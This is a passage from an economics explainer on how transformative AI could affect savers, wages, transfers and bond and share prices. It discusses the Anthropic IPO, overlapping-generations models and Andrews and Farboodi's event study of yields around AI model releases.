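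Small savers who own an index fund also lose money when new firms take business from listed ones. Those who buy after share prices have fallen to reflect these losses can still earn a normal return.

Savers also need to be able to keep what they own. *On owning galaxies* criticises the assumption that property rights will survive a sudden leap in AI and that today's shares could one day buy moons. *Keeping capital is the challenge* accepts that capital will matter more, but argues that it will hold its value only while reliable information is available. An investor who can't tell real accounts from forged ones might lose everything in a boom. If the worker faced even a 5% yearly risk of losing all her savings to fraud or confiscation, she would have only a 60% chance of still having them after ten years.

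### What changed when Anthropic went public

Small investors could not buy Anthropic shares on a stock exchange until November 2026, when the company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share in the largest stock market listing ever (Rogers 2026, *Anthropic makes mega $81B IPO*). Anyone with a brokerage account can now own part of a leading AI developer, which weakens the argument that ordinary savers can't invest in such firms.

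People with modest savings are buying late, however. *Anthropic's $81 Billion IPO Could Make Early Investors Billions* (International Business Times, 2026) contrasts the gains of early private investors with the risks facing people who buy now. When the shares began trading at $111.50 (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*), investors who had received them at the offer price were already 34% ahead, and everyone else had to pay the higher price.

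Anthropic considered reserving up to 20% of its initial public offering for individual investors (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*). An analyst quoted in the article called money from small investors "less sensitive to price", which may be one reason a seller would welcome it.

The listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The company would have to be worth about $16 trillion by 2036 for buyers at the offer price to earn 27% a year for ten years, assuming it paid no dividends and issued no new shares. That could happen if AI growth is explosive, but small savers have missed the stage when the company could grow a thousandfold.

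Many people with modest savings won't own Anthropic shares soon. FitzGerald (2026), in *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion*, explains that index rules and the company's losses will keep it out of funds that track the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, until late 2027 at the earliest. Terzo (2026), in *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)*, says that such a fund may never own it. Other index funds may buy it earlier, but a small holding would not replace a wage. If Anthropic made up 2% of the worker's $50,000 fund and its price rose tenfold, she would gain $9,000.

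### When the young earn too little to buy capital

The worker in these examples has savings, but young people usually have very little and have to buy capital out of their wages. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) shows how better machines could leave every later generation worse off.

People in their model live for two periods. The young have no skills and do work that machines can also do. They spend half their wage and invest the rest in machines and in their own training, both of which pay off when they are old. In the paper's example, machines suddenly become ten times as productive:

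| | Before | When machines improve | One generation later | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Total output | 18.1 | 51.9 | 27.7 | 22.7 |
| Lifetime wellbeing of those who are young then | 5.76 | 5.70 | 4.58 | 4.58 |

People who are already old when the machines improve own both the machines and the skills, so their lifetime wellbeing is 11.22, almost twice that of the generation before. The young earn half as much as their parents did at the same age, so they invest half as much. The next generation then starts work in an economy with less capital, and its wages are lower still.

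Those later generations do get a much higher return. The model's equations imply that each unit saved pays about four times as much as before. But their wages are 60% lower, and it would take a return more than six times as high to make up for that. (The paper says that machines and unskilled workers together receive half of all income, but the figures in its table fit a share of 60%.)

Better machines don't always lower wages. In this example, where skilled work receives 40% of income, the young lose only if the elasticity of substitution between them and machines is above 2.5. Sachs and Kotlikoff assume that machines can replace the young perfectly. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole are below one, so the model describes a possible future rather than the recent past.

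In some versions of the model in *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), small advances make later generations poorer, while large ones make them richer. Losses are more likely when people save little.

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2019) describes a slower decline that starts with a boom. In Kotlikoff's explanation in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, young people either write software or provide services that need no software, such as leading prayers. When software starts to last longer, programmers can charge more for it, so young people earn more, save more and buy more capital. But old programs pile up, and new programmers have to compete with code written by people who have retired or died. Wages and saving then fall, and the economy may end up producing less than it did before software lasted longer.

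Kotlikoff says one journal after another rejected the paper as too conjectural. Its result depends on older people spending all their wealth before they die, but in reality people leave a good deal behind. If the owners of capital also save much of their income, the capital stock need not shrink when the young save less.

Inheritance would still leave the young dependent on their parents. Trammell and Patel note that wages now let each generation build its own wealth, and that full automation would end this. Unless parents passed on money earlier, people might be poor for most of their lives and very rich at the end.

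### Who would pay for transfers?

Sachs and Kotlikoff argue that governments should share the gains rather than block the machines. In their example, the government unexpectedly takes about a fifth of the machines from the old when productivity jumps. It rents them out, uses some of the income to replace worn-out machines, and gives the rest to the young. A young person's wage is still only about 2, but the payment adds about 5, and long-run wellbeing rises to 16.4, nearly three times the original level.

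The old are also better off than they would be without the better machines, with a wellbeing of 10.48 instead of 5.76, so everyone gains. But the old would have had 11.22 with the machines and no levy, so they would have good reason to vote against the levy. If they expected it, they could move their wealth abroad first.

Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (*Immiserizing Automation*, 2026) find the same kind of conflict without any shortage of savings. In their model, people do junior work to gain experience for better-paid senior work. When machines take over junior tasks at only slightly lower cost, junior wages fall and senior wages rise. Because people value early income more, fewer choose careers that depend on experience, and output falls in the long run. Workers who are already senior gain because they get the higher senior wage without having worked for the reduced junior wage. Any policy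 that prevented the fall in output would hurt at least some workers.

Their evidence from US industries fits this account. Where robots mainly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the workforce grew older, and pay rose more steeply with age. But they estimate that robots raised total output, assuming realistic cost savings. Two workers with $50,000 in savings, one aged 55 and the other 25, could therefore fare very differently.

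The outcome also depends on how the government helps. In a model with several world regions, Benzell, Kotlikoff and LaGarda find that a basic income can make automation benefit all generations in a region. Benzell and colleagues warn that blunter measures, such as weakening intellectual property rights or restricting how much people work, can make things worse.

Explosive growth would make transfers easier to afford. *Hedging the Singularity* points out that even very wasteful transfers would then work. If the economy grew tenfold, and the government collected 10% of output and wasted half of that revenue, the rest would still give each person half of today's output per head. Trammell and Patel add that governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage them to work hard.

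It is less clear whether governments would do it. In his Mercatus Center interview, Halperin called redistribution "a really hard problem" and was surprised that economists had done so little work on the best policy. Growiec and colleagues suggest a basic income tied to capital income and paid for by taxing capital, as an alternative to universal basic capital. A payment fixed in dollars would soon fall far behind capital owners' incomes.

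L Rudolf L (2024) is more pessimistic in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. He argues that states have looked after their people partly because they needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and that AI would remove this incentive. He thinks a basic income is plausible in democracies, but notes that only about 13% of people live in liberal democracies and that governments would find it hard to extend payments to foreigners.

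### Save more, save less or save differently?

Many readers took that essay as advice to get rich before AI arrives, but L Rudolf L wrote that he would be sad if anyone took a job in finance because of it. He later said in the comments that he wasn't really interested in whether individuals should save. He did write that AI raises the stakes of personal finance over the next two to ten years. He argued that rich people now struggle to turn money into results because talent is rare and hard to hire. With AI, anyone with enough money could run as many copies of a brilliant model as they liked, and people without capital would lose their main way of rising in the world.

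*Thoughts on the eve of AGI* (2025) reports the best-known case against saving, which comes from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He argues that AI might end up running a planned economy in which money is worthless, or that everybody might become so rich that extra savings would hardly make them happier. In either case, he thinks people should use their time and money now to influence how AI develops. A commenter on L Rudolf L's essay illustrates the second possibility by comparing the gain from owning a whole planet instead of half of one with the gain from living in a nice house today instead of a cheap flat.

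Both sides can be right, depending on what a saver would have to live on otherwise. The table shows how much good a dollar does if she saves it for ten years, compared with spending it now. A figure above 1 favours saving, leaving impatience aside:

| Her consumption in ten years | 5% return, γ = 1 | 27% return, γ = 1 | 27% return, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 3.3 | 22 | 44 |
| Same as today's | 1.6 | 11 | 11 |
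| Ten times today's | 0.16 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

Saving is extremely worthwhile for a person who loses her job to AI and gets little help. If a generous basic income instead makes her ten times richer, saving makes almost no difference or is a mistake. The economy may be growing just as fast in both cases, so the dispute is less about how powerful AI will be than about who will receive the income. A person who is unsure which case to expect has good reason to save something, because saving would help her much more in the bad case than it would hurt her in the good one.

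That reasoning fails if small savers also lose their property in the bad case. A society that let the unemployed go hungry might not protect their index funds either. But the very rich would want strong property rights for themselves, and it might be simpler to enforce the same rules for everyone.

*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* advises readers to "take the Italy trip" now, because the trip will add less to their lives if they become rich, and they can't take it if they die. A commenter replies that $1,000 might grow to $1 million by 2040 and buy things that don't exist yet. That would require a return of more than 50% a year, about twice the 27% return in the automated economy. At 27%, the $1,000 would grow to roughly $28,000.

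Scott Alexander thinks fear of a "permanent underclass" is mostly confined to well-off people in Silicon Valley. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he argues that most futures end in either extinction or plenty for all. Even if a few people owned everything, he expects their charity would make everyone else rich, and he notes that Anthropic's chief executive has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. A commenter on L Rudolf L's essay objects that this relies on rich people staying generous towards distant strangers while AI transforms their culture.

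Elon Musk has said that if his forecasts for AI come true, "saving for retirement will be irrelevant" (Market Realist, *Elon Musk says people shouldn't save up for retirement*). According to a commentary in TribLive written in reply, AI may disappoint. Share prices would then fall, tax revenue would be lower, and governments would struggle to pay for pensions, so people would need their own savings more than ever.

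A contributor to *How much money should we be saving for retirement* would save only for a retirement five to ten years away, because they see a person's distant future self as almost somebody else. The discussion also mentions people who suggest saving more than usual if AI may come soon. A middle course would be to save in proportion to the chance that the money will still be useful. Someone who normally saves $10,000 a year and sees a 40% chance that AI will make savings useless would save $6,000. That rule makes little sense for people who expect to lose their jobs to AI and need the money. The cut is also too large for a cautious person. With γ at 2, a 40% chance that the money will be useless is a reason to lower planned retirement spending, relative to today's spending, by about 23%, not 40%.

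Todd recommends saving more before wages collapse. For a worker with $50,000 in savings, the choice of assets may matter as much as the amount she adds. Enough cash to cover a year or two of expenses would keep her from having to sell shares in a slump, and a broad share fund would give her some of the profits if machines replaced her. A 30-year bond at a fixed 2% would be a poor substitute for either the cash or the shares.

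Todd also suggests obtaining citizenship of a country that is likely to control the wealth from AI. For someone with modest savings, this could be worth more than anything they can save. If the country paid its citizens a basic income of $20,000 a year, that would equal the annual return on $74,000 at 27%, or on $400,000 at 5%.

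## Do today's bond and share prices show that investors expect explosive growth?

Today's bond and share prices do not show that investors expect explosive growth. Prices might help savers judge how likely it is, because investors lose money when they are wrong. Current prices are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief among investors that explosive growth will probably start within ten years, but they are consistent with anything from almost no chance to a large chance that it will start within thirty.

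### The 2023 argument

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that people were lending for decades at very low real rates. The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6% and had averaged 0.7% over the year. In autumn 2021, the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%, so its buyers agreed to get back less than a third of their purchasing power. People who expected to be dead or enormously rich by then would have had little reason to accept those terms. So either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or they were mistaken and interest rates were too low.

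Chow and colleagues put AI forecasts into the standard model to estimate how high rates should be, with γ at 1 and impatience at 1%. They based the forecasts on Ajeya Cotra's, with a 2% chance of transformative AI each year until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% after that. They assumed that when it arrives, there is a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps from 1.8% to 30%. The model gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if AI never arrives. The danger of the technology barely changes the rate, which is 5.8% if AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to kill everyone.

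A third possibility is that the model is wrong about how growth affects interest rates, for example because lenders fear losing their wages to AI.

### Turning a yield into a probability

Suppose a bond pays $1 in T years, and there is a probability p that a takeoff comes first. By "takeoff" I mean either explosive growth or extinction. If the dollar is worth almost nothing to the lender after a takeoff, the bond's price falls by the fraction p. Spread over T years, this adds

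−ln(1 − p)/T

to the bond's yield:

| Chance of a takeoff within the bond's life | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

The formula comes close to the results of the full model that Chow and colleagues used:

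| Forecast for transformative AI | Implied chance within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year rate, full model | Rise in the 30-year rate, formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 15% | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 30% | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Based on Cotra | 63% | 3.1 points | 3.3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 88% | 6.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 98% | 13.0 points | 13.9 points |

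The formula gives slightly higher numbers because it treats every takeoff as if it made the bond worthless. If growth jumps from 2% to 30% only a year before the bond pays out, the payment keeps about three-quarters of its value to the lender. The difference is largest for shorter bonds. If a takeoff is equally likely at any time in the next ten years, a 20% chance of one adds 1.4 percentage points to the ten-year yield instead of 2.2. For a 30-year bond, the same correction lowers the figure only from 0.74 to 0.65.

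The formula also fails if the takeoff is too small to make money nearly worthless to the lender. Let m be the payment's value to the lender after a takeoff, relative to its value without one. The added yield is then −ln(1 − p + pm)/T. Suppose there is a 20% chance that growth rises immediately to 5% and stays there. After 30 years, m is about 0.4, so the 30-year yield rises by 0.4 points instead of 0.7.

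If lenders become poorer in the boom, the chance of a takeoff can lower yields instead of raising them. For example, if a takeoff would halve lenders' consumption and γ is 1, then m is 2, and a 20% chance of a takeoff lowers the 30-year yield by 0.6 percentage points. A low yield could therefore mean either that lenders expect no takeoff or that they expect one to make them poorer.

### What yields have done since then

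Real yields have risen a lot since the 2023 argument. FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* gives the official monthly averages for 30-year TIPS. The table takes its latest figures from Vizer's *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (2026) and Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026).

| | Start of 2023 | December 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year TIPS | 1.6% (end of 2022) | 1.85% | 2.90% (December 4) |
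| 30-year TIPS | 1.42% (January average) | 2.58% | About 2.95% (September 24) |

If AI caused the whole increase in yields, we can use the formula to work out the chance of a takeoff from the size of the increase. A rise of 1.3 points in the ten-year yield corresponds to a 12% chance of a takeoff within ten years, and a rise of 1.5 points in the 30-year yield corresponds to a 37% chance within thirty. If the takeoff is equally likely to happen at any time in each period, the chances become 18% and 42%.

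These percentages assume that investors saw no chance of a takeoff in January 2023. They also assume that yields would otherwise have stayed where they were. Nobody can observe what the yield would be in a world without AI, and the answer depends heavily on that number:

| Assumed 30-year real yield without AI | Implied chance of a takeoff within 30 years |
|---|---|
| −0.42% (December 2021) | 64% |
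| 1.42% (January 2023) | 37% |
| 2.16% (February 2010) | 21% |
| 2.8% (Chow and colleagues' model without AI) | 4% |
| 3.465% (an auction in October 2001) | None |

The 2001 figure comes from Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026), a report on an August auction that produced the highest 30-year real yield in nearly 25 years. Investors in 2001 surely didn't demand 3.5% because they expected explosive growth from AI. Real yields near 3% are high compared with the past fifteen years, but they can occur without AI.

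The timing of the rise doesn't follow AI progress closely either. By January 2025, the 30-year yield had already reached 2.50%, about 70% of the way to its September 2026 level. It then rose by less than a tenth of a point over the rest of 2025, a year of rapid progress in AI.

### Other reasons for higher real rates

Over the past year, the ten-year real yield rose by 1.05 points and the 30-year by only about 0.37. Most of the change therefore concerns the next ten years. The two yields together imply a real rate for years 11 to 30, and it stayed just below 3% throughout. (The comparison is rough, because the latest 30-year figure is ten weeks older than the ten-year one.)

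Yields would have moved this way if investors had raised their estimate of the chance of a takeoff within ten years by ten percentage points and changed no other expectations. That would add 1.05 points to the ten-year yield and 0.35 to the 30-year yield. But yields would also have moved this way if investors had expected the central bank to keep interest rates high for several years.

The central bank is the more likely explanation for the rise in yields. Vizer's figures imply that the yield on ordinary two-year bonds rose by 1.27 percentage points over the year, more than the 0.90 points for ten-year bonds. Even explosive growth could not make a repayment worthless within two years. Consumer prices in October were 4.1% higher than a year earlier (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*), and the central bank raised its rate in September. Tipswatch also attributes the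 2026 rise in real yields mostly to an inflation shock.

An inflation shock can raise real yields, even though they exclude inflation, because investors expect the central bank to bring inflation down by holding real rates high. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the increase in ten-year yields between February and September 2026 was in real yields. Expected inflation for the next ten years fell slightly over the past twelve months, to 2.11% a year.

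Statistical models can split a yield into the short-term rates that investors expect and a "term premium", the extra return they want for tying up their money. The New York Fed estimates that expected short-term rates account for about 0.54 percentage points of the past year's rise in the ordinary ten-year yield, and the term premium for about 0.36. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports that the economist Tom Lawler compared three such models and also found that expected short-term rates were the main factor. These models don't show why investors expect higher rates, but an AI boom is one possible reason.

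Government borrowing could explain part of the increase in real yields since 2023. The real interest rate balances the assets savers want to hold against the assets on offer. An ageing population saving for retirement adds to demand, which pushes rates down. Government deficits add to supply, as do the bonds companies sell to build data centres, and this pushes rates up. A common rule of thumb is that US interest rates rise by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points when government debt grows by ten percentage points of output. By that rule, debt would have to grow by roughly 45 to 65 points of output to explain the whole 1.3-point rise in the ten-year real yield. It has grown much less than that, though investors also take future deficits into account.

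AI has increased borrowing for data centres, but this isn't evidence that anyone expects explosive growth. A company will borrow to build one if it expects enough paying customers over the next few years, even if it expects the economy to keep growing at 2%. A fall in housebuilding, caused partly by high interest rates, has so far offset much of the effect of this borrowing on real rates. If housebuilding recovered while AI spending kept rising, there would be more upward pressure on real rates.

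Arellano of the Minneapolis Fed says AI "definitely" raises the natural rate in the short and medium run. Central bankers as a group are less certain. The minutes of their June 2026 meeting mention AI more than 20 times, up from one mention a year earlier, and call it an important source of uncertainty in the forecasts. DoubleLine's *The Parallel Rise in Real and Nominal Yields* (2026) quotes Warsh telling reporters in July that real yields had become "materially higher" within six weeks.

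### What AI spending says about growth

Technology companies are investing far more in AI than bond prices suggest. The capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter put it at $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027. The 2026 figure is about 2.4% of US output, while investment in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5%.

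Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI would have to be to justify this spending. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what wore out. This implies that the companies owned about $620 billion of equipment. In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to its productivity.

If AI became 2.7 times as productive, the companies would want about $1,670 billion of equipment, so they would have to buy another $1,050 billion. Replacing worn-out equipment would cost a further $155 billion in the first year and about $1,250 billion over the next three. The total is close to the $2,452 billion that the five firms are expected to spend between 2024 and 2027. Their managers are therefore acting as if AI has become, or is about to become, 2.7 times as productive.

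The AI sector was only about 3% of the economy before the boom, so a 2.7-fold increase adds about five percentage points to total output. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. If both happen, the AI sector would be nearly twenty times its original size, and output in 2030 would be 58% higher than without AI (the paper's introduction gives about 40%). They call this the "singularity" scenario and give it a 25% chance. The 58% gain works out to about 12% a year over four years on top of normal growth, still well short of explosive growth.

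Some AI developers expect more. Wachter and Wachter translate Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" into 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. That would add $52 trillion to annual output and require about three further booms, one more than in the singularity scenario.

The spending data support only the first boom. Wachter and Wachter assumed the two 50% chances because they represent the greatest possible uncertainty. They also estimated the 2027 figure themselves, since no company had given formal guidance for that year. If spending in 2027 matched 2026, the productivity increase would be 2.4-fold instead of 2.7-fold.

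Managers may also be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications firms laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. Each of today's companies may be investing as if it will win most of the market, which they can't all do. The productivity increase needed to justify each firm's plans, calculated separately, ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) warns that the spending could become the largest misallocation of capital in history. A manager who is cautious, or who wants to keep AI scarce and expensive, would instead invest less than the technology justified.

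Wachter and Wachter use share prices to infer what investors expect after 2030. In May 2026, the S&P 500 index of large US companies cost about 94 times its yearly dividends, a dividend yield of 1.06%. They add an equity premium of 5% to a 30-year TIPS yield of 2.7% to get a discount rate of about 8%. Since the dividend yield equals the discount rate minus expected dividend growth, investors must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year after inflation. Growth that fast would require a 2.7-fold boom about once every 25 years.

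This is the weakest part of the calculation. The 5% premium is an assumption, and lowering it by one percentage point lowers expected growth by the same amount. Companies also return money to shareholders by buying back shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total dividends. If they bought back 2% of their shares each year, total dividends would have to grow by only about 5% a year.

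The paper also shows how bond yields could rise only slightly even when investors think a boom is likely. The safe rate in its model rises by only about half a percentage point. Applying the takeoff formula to that rise gives a 14% chance of a takeoff within thirty years, yet investors in the model see a 75% chance of at least one more boom by 2030. The formula misses these booms because they don't make money worthless and because the added risk holds the safe rate down.

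### The share sell-off of autumn 2026

High share prices don't show that investors expect explosive growth. With γ at 1 and impatience at 1%, a share should cost 100 times its yearly dividend whether the economy grows at 2% or 30%, as calculated earlier. The S&P 500's price-to-dividend ratio of 94 is therefore consistent with either growth rate.

The fall in AI shares is just as hard to interpret, because investors' reported worries are mostly about the next few years. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI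 spending, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data-centre construction.

Very small changes in expectations can move prices this much. At a price-dividend ratio of 94, the discount rate is only 1.06 percentage points above expected dividend growth. If that gap widens by 0.14 points, the price falls by 12%. The cause could be that investors became slightly less hopeful about growth or slightly more worried about risk, and it is impossible to tell which from the price alone.

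Bond prices give a little evidence about whether investors have given up a strong belief in explosive growth. If they had, real yields should have fallen sharply. Instead, inflation-linked government bonds around the world lost 1.91% in November, according to Bloomberg figures reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026). That suggests real yields rose by perhaps 0.2 percentage points. According to the article, investors worried less about inflation as oil prices fell, and more about high interest rates and a slowdown in AI investment.

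The sell-off probably happened because investors became less sure of AI companies' profits, without changing their minds much about whether explosive growth would come. Good news about AI could in theory also have caused it. With γ at 2, share prices would fall by 12% if investors suddenly saw a 13% chance that explosive growth was about to begin. But the ten-year real yield would then have jumped by about 1.4 percentage points, and nothing like that happened.

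### Would informed investors correct a wrong price?

The 2023 argument assumes that someone would bet against long-term bonds if their yields were clearly too low. Chow and colleagues estimate that about $1 trillion was at stake. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds, which would lose roughly 12% of their value, or about $2 trillion, if interest rates rose by three percentage points. Slightly more than half of that loss would fall on bonds with more than ten years to maturity.

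They also give examples of investors working out things that the public did not know. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, share price movements seem to have pointed to the firm responsible before any official finding. In 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461% after the first hydrogen bomb tests, though nobody had announced that the bombs contained lithium. In both cases, however, some people already knew the answer, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive.

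Anyone who followed Chow and colleagues' advice to bet on higher rates would have made money. The 30-year real yield rose from 1.42% to 2.95% over three years and eight months, enough for a 30-year bond that makes its only payment at maturity to lose about 29% of its value after inflation. The bet would have made money even if AI had nothing to do with the rise.

The same bet could also have lost an investor most of their money. Between October and December 2023, the average 30-year real yield fell from 2.48% to 1.95%, which raised the price of such a bond by about 17%. An investor who had bet $100 against the bond with $20 of their own money would have lost about $17 in those two months.

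Investors who bet on higher interest rates can also lose money while they wait for others to agree. Suppose a 30-year bond has a real yield of 3%, an investor is sure that the yield should be 6%, and cash earns 1% after inflation. The investor borrows the bond, sells it and keeps the proceeds in cash. If the yield rises to 6% the next day, the profit is 58% of the sale proceeds. If it rises only after ten years, the profit is 35%, or about 3% a year. If it is still 3% after ten years, the investor has lost 24%. Someone who expects a takeoff in twelve years may not want to wait ten years for a return of 3% a year.

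Professional traders have even less reason to wait, because their employers and clients judge them on much shorter periods. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' essay points out that the trading firm Jane Street, many of whose employees follow debates about AI, doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates. A trader who wanted to make such bets would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere. Another commenter describes a trap in which each investor stays out of the trade because they doubt that enough others will follow.

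Many owners of long-term bonds, such as pension funds and insurers, buy them to match payments they have promised decades ahead, rather than to act on a forecast. In September 2026, the US Treasury offered to buy back up to $6 billion of long-term bonds, and holders offered less than that. Kotok suspects that they needed the bonds to match their obligations. Investors like these may keep their bonds whatever they think of AI, so any change in price has to come from other investors' trading.

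One commenter doubts that traders have any probability of transformative AI in mind. If they don't, prices contain no information about it, however many traders there are. Others reply that people who ignore an important probability are missing a chance to profit, so someone should eventually notice.

The commenters also disagree about whether the market reacted too slowly to Covid-19. US share prices began to crash on February 20, 2020, when some commenters had already been preparing for the virus for weeks. One side sees this as a clear market failure. The other notes that February 21 was the first day on which at least three countries besides China each reported more than ten new cases, so investors may have been waiting for proof that the virus was spreading. Any mistake lasted weeks at most, whereas investors could be wrong about 2050 for decades before events exposed the error.

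The ten-year yield is better evidence than the 30-year one because more investors think ten years ahead, and a bet on that period pays off sooner. If investors generally believed in a 50% chance of a takeoff within ten years, the ten-year yield should be four to seven percentage points higher than it would be without AI. It is 2.90% today, so without AI it would have to be about −1% or lower. The ten-year real yield was last that low in early March 2022, when the central bank was still holding its rate near zero. Such a low yield is hard to believe now, with inflation above 4% and the central bank raising rates.

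It is much more plausible that investors see a small chance of a takeoff. A 5% chance within ten years would add at most half a percentage point to the ten-year yield, which is less than the yield moved for other reasons in 2026.

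## How do bond yields move when new AI models are released?

Long-term US bond yields tended to fall around the release of new AI models between late 2022 and the end of 2025. The Ramsey rule predicts that yields should rise if better models make people expect faster growth or a greater danger of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi, who first documented the falls, think they show that investors take transformative AI seriously, but the evidence doesn't show what investors expect transformative AI to do.

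### How an event study works

Many things besides AI affect the level of bond yields, so economists use event studies, which measure how yields change around the dates when news arrives. Suppose the 20-year yield is 4.50% three weeks before a company releases a new model and 4.35% three weeks afterwards. The yield has fallen by 15 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

A fall in bond yields after one model release proves little about the release's effect, because an inflation report or a bank failure may have caused it. Over many releases, unrelated news should raise yields about as often as it lowers them. If yields still fall on average, the releases are the likely cause, unless something else regularly happens at the same time.

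Bond prices are a better measure than share prices of how much growth investors expect. A share price can rise just because investors expect one company to earn more, whereas a safe government bond pays a fixed sum, so its price changes only when investors value future money differently. Share prices would also have been little help because Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting change in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's share price around model releases.

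### Thirty releases

The July 2026 version of their paper covers major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These companies' models appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The paper includes 30 release dates, from ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 to GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, and more than half are in 2025.

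Andrews and Farboodi measure yields over a window of either 15 or 30 trading days (about three or six weeks) on each side of a release. They start before the release because some people see a model before the public does. For example, the testing organisation METR had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its release. But a long window also includes more unrelated news.

Many of the windows overlap. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, one day after xAI's Grok 4.1 and four trading days after OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Andrews and Farboodi therefore use a regression that divides each day's change in yields among the nearby releases. It assumes that every release has the same effect after the same number of days, which can't be exactly right.

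On average, yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after a new model's release. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Yields on ordinary government bonds, TIPS and corporate bonds all fell, but government bond trading volume showed no unusual change.

### Could the falls be due to chance?

Yields often move by 10 basis points, so Andrews and Farboodi use three tests to check whether these falls are larger or more regular than chance would produce.

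The permutation test picks random trading days, with as many in each calendar year as there were real releases, and measures how yields changed around them. It repeats this 5,000 times. If few of the random sets show a change as large as the change around the real releases, chance is a poor explanation for it.

The time-shift test keeps the real release dates but slides the whole history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. Unlike the permutation test, it allows for one company's release prompting another's. But it needs many months of data after the last release, so it leaves out the last eight dates.

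The rank-correlation test ranks the releases by how much yields changed, and again by how much the forecast date for general AI changed on the prediction site Metaculus. It then checks whether the two rankings are similar.

Each test gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Because the paper tests twelve yields, a few low p-values could occur by chance, so the table gives p-values corrected for this. "Faster" releases are the 17 around which the Metaculus date moved closer, and "slower" ones are the 13 around which it moved further away.

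| Test | Releases | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Time shift | All up to July 7, 2025 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Permutation | Faster | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Time shift | Faster | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Permutation | Slower | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Time shift | Slower | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rank correlation | All 30 | 0.003 | 0.441 |

For all releases together, the evidence is suggestive at best. Only one of the four p-values is below 0.05, and it comes from the shorter window, although the paper's baseline is the longer one. Andrews and Farboodi point out that a reader who picks the better result from the two windows should double its p-value, which raises 0.039 to 0.078. For the faster releases, the p-value stays below 0.05 even when doubled from 0.007 to 0.014.

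Several other checks support the result for the faster releases. The result changes little when any single date is left out, including March 14, 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed four days earlier, which could have lowered yields for reasons unrelated to AI. Leaving out two or three dates never reverses the direction, though some combinations make the result statistically insignificant. Yields also fell around faster releases in each of the three years, and the fall in long-term yields remains significant after adjusting for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

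### Releases that brought good news about AI

This split uses a Metaculus forecast of when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, control robots in general tasks and do well on knowledge tests. When the median forecast moved to an earlier date, Andrews and Farboodi infer that the release showed faster progress than people had expected. Yields fell clearly around these releases and hardly changed around the others.

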